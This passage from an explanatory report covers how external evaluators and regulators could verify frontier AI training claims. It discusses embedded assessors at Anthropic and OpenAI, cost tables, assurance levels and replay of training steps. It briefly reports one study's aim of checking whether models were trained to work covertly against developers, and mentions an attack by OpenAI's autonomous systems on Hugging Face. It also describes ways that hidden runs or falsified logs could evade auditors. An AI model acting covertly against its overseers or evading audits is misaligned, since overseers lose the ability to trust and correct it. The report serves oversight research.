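The choice between inference checks and training checks affects which agreements governments could enforce. Lui explains that inference checks could support a pause on training, while training checks could let some training continue within agreed limits, such as a cap on total computing. If governments develop only inference checks, they will have no technical way to verify a cap when they want to allow training again. Inference checks also can't replace training records for the other safety claims. A customer could have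 proof that the tested weights produced every answer and still not know whether the developer trained them on the test questions.

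## What would external verifiers need, and what access do they have now?

To check how a developer trained a model, external verifiers need records that only the developer has. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let a few invited evaluators see parts of these records. None of the terms announced so far mentions letting an outsider re-run any training.

### How far does each verifier trust the developer?

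An invited evaluator works under a contract with the company and usually assumes that the company's records are genuine. The evaluator needs enough checkpoints, data and test results to judge the company's claims, and access to staff who can explain them. It must protect methods that a competitor could copy. It also needs the right to publish unwelcome conclusions and to say what it couldn't examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits an essential part of its work at OpenAI.

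Regulators can demand documents and punish false answers, so they depend less on the developer's goodwill. They need records that the developer committed to before any investigation began. They must keep trade secrets confidential but explain a penalty well enough for the developer to contest it.

Customers mostly want to know that they are using the tested model and that someone they trust has checked the developer's other claims. They rarely need to see training records themselves. They also want their conversations kept private. If a check fails, a customer needs evidence, such as a signed answer, to show a regulator or a court.

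A rival state has to assume that the developer, its government and its chip supplier might all cheat, so it needs evidence from equipment it trusts, such as the guarded sites in Cankaya's design. The developer's government will want the inspectors to learn almost nothing else, because a full training record would show a rival how to build the model. The two governments might agree to publish only whether each inspection passed.

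### What each claim requires

The costs in this table come from the earlier examples of a $100 million training run, except for the last row.

| Claim | Reproducibility required | Records needed | Access needed | Likely cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the tested one | None for training; recomputed answers must match exactly or closely | Hash of the whole set-up; log of prompts, answers and seeds | The weights, or attestations or proofs from the provider | Seconds of computing per answer | Secrecy of the weights and conversations |
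| Training used a certain dataset | Bitwise, for sampled steps | Committed data in training order, seeds and full checkpoints | The sampled data and checkpoints, and the code | $6,000 for 60 steps, plus storage | Missing records |
| Training did not use certain documents | Bitwise, for every step | Unbroken record from the random starting weights to the released ones | All the data and every step | Up to $100 million | Cost, and searches that miss reworded text |
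| The developer applied its supervised fine-tuning | Bitwise, for the whole procedure | Checkpoints before and after, examples, code and seeds | All of these records | $9,000 | Secrecy |
| The developer applied its reinforcement learning | Bitwise for weight updates, using recorded rollouts | Rollouts, scores, seeds and every version of the weights | These records, plus the graders and test environments | $10 million to $100 million in full; less for a sample | Missing records, and nondeterminism when regenerating rollouts |
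| Training used no more than a stated amount of computing | Approximate | List of chips, log of every job, and power or network records | The data centres and their accounts | Perhaps several million dollars a year | Secrecy and hidden runs |

Rounding differences affect most of these checks. A developer that plans ahead can remove most of these differences for a few percent of the training cost, but they are a much bigger obstacle to checking existing models whose developers didn't.

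The claim about how much computing was used needs the least precision. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite two legal thresholds for the most closely regulated models, 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. An estimate off by 20% would still put Llama 3.1 between them.

Ruling out undeclared training is harder. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, could do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the developer left an eighth of that unexplained, it could be hiding a training run the size of Llama 3.1's. Brundage and colleagues call tracking all this computation "compute accounting" and say it is technically difficult to do well.

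### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started to receive this access. Anthropic says it shows evaluators more than it shows the public because it can't publish every safety-relevant detail of training and computing without revealing commercially sensitive information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace.

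METR had already begun an assessment in August to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute. It didn't need to replay any training.

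Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and describes the important gaps. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

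### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the details:

- *Apollo Research*, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They get selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. One claim they will assess is that training didn't give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers.
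- *METR* can sample checkpoints and rollouts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can read the records of systems that monitored the run for misbehaviour.
- *Transluce*, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can read many transcripts from earlier training runs.
- *Goodfire* studies models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training. It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings.

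Some outsiders can now see parts of a frontier developer's training record. OpenAI says assessors may receive materials such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. These are most of what an assessor would need to replay a training step. The assessor would also need the optimizer's state, the random seeds and the exact batches, and the run would have to be deterministic.

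OpenAI decides how much each assessor sees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

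Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

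In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. An inconclusive result would still be useful, as long as Apollo can explain which missing evidence prevented a finding.

### What can regulators demand?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model. To do so, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

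The Act also requires developers to document their training methods, data and computing. It doesn't require them to save checkpoints and random seeds or to make training repeatable, and it doesn't expressly empower the Commission to re-run training. The Commission could ask for whatever training logs exist, but an exact replay might be impossible by then.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state less access. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious incidents and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not give the state routine power to inspect training records or repeat a run.

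SB 53 could still make some safety claims more trustworthy. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. A developer that redacts a required document must keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but the law doesn't require anyone to check the unredacted one against the training run.

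### How much confidence does this access justify?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much people can rely on an audit. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | Evidence about training | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements | Undisclosed runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
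| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of logs, parts of the training data, and compute records | Undisclosed runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Compromised monitoring or hardware, and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all systems, checked with trusted hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

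At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests but not its training. "Proof of training" first appears at AAL-3, so re-executing training steps seems to fit best there. Re-execution for a rival state, with network taps and guarded sites, would belong at AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues describe as suitable for verifying treaties.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with significant investment, auditors might be ready for AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, though it covered a narrower subject than a full audit. The OpenAI pilots provide some AAL-2 access, but their length is closer to AAL-1. Neither company lets evaluators examine any system or decision they choose, as AAL-3 would require.

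Vishwarupe and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction and limit what a developer may claim. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require an inventory of the safety claims in each paper. For every claim, the researchers would state its scope, the evidence needed to check it, and one of three tiers of disclosure:

1. *Public:* anyone can get the code, data and instructions needed to repeat the evaluation. The claim can then count as an ordinary scientific result.
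2. *Controlled:* a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the evidence, and the public gets a summary of the methods and results with reasons for any redactions. The claim has strong but qualified support.
3. *Restricted:* nobody outside can examine the evidence, even in confidence. The paper may mention the claim as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

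Most evidence from replaying a frontier run would belong in the controlled tier, because the replay needs secret data and weights. A developer's claim that its model never saw the test questions belongs in the restricted tier if the developer lets nobody check it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index that found no major developer adequately reported how much its training and test data overlapped.

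The proposal would cover only NeurIPS submissions, and developers can publish a system card without any conference's approval. But a regulator or large customer could apply the same rule and refuse to rely on claims in the restricted tier.

### Are people better value than exact replay?

Nobody has measured how much assurance each method provides per dollar, but human reviewers can find problems that a replay would reproduce without revealing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public and private versions of the report with other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a concern that repeating their training bit for bit would not have raised.

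People can also look beyond the run they came to inspect. An auditor might confirm every detail of a company's public model but miss a more dangerous model that the company uses internally, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find such blind spots. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

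A developer could falsify the record by removing a dataset from the log before the auditors arrive, and the employees they interview might not know it was removed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors at AAL-2 assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Falsified records are harder to hide when auditors replay part of the training, because an edited log won't reproduce the recorded weights if the auditor picks an affected step.

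Evaluators may also be too close to the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR has published a disagreement with Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, but doing so doesn't give it the power to demand records.

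Replay doesn't give verifiers authority over the developer either, since the developer has to supply the checkpoints and can refuse. Replay can't reveal a secret training run, but an employee might, especially if the law protects whistleblowers.

I think an invited evaluator or a regulator should prioritize human reviewers and use replay to test the records those reviewers rely on. Three hundred random checks would cost $30,000, or 3% of a $1 million audit, and would probably expose a developer that had falsified 1% of its training steps. The developer would also have to pay for deterministic training and checkpoint storage.

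Money for the checks is unlikely to be the main constraint. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than 60 times the $3 million estimated for 30,000 checks of a frontier run. According to the same announcement, no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

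Interviews could also help the auditor choose which training steps to replay. If an engineer mentions that the team replaced a dataset in the sixth week, the auditor can replay steps from that week as well as a random selection. A rival state couldn't rely on interviews in the same way, because the developer's government might tell the staff what to say.
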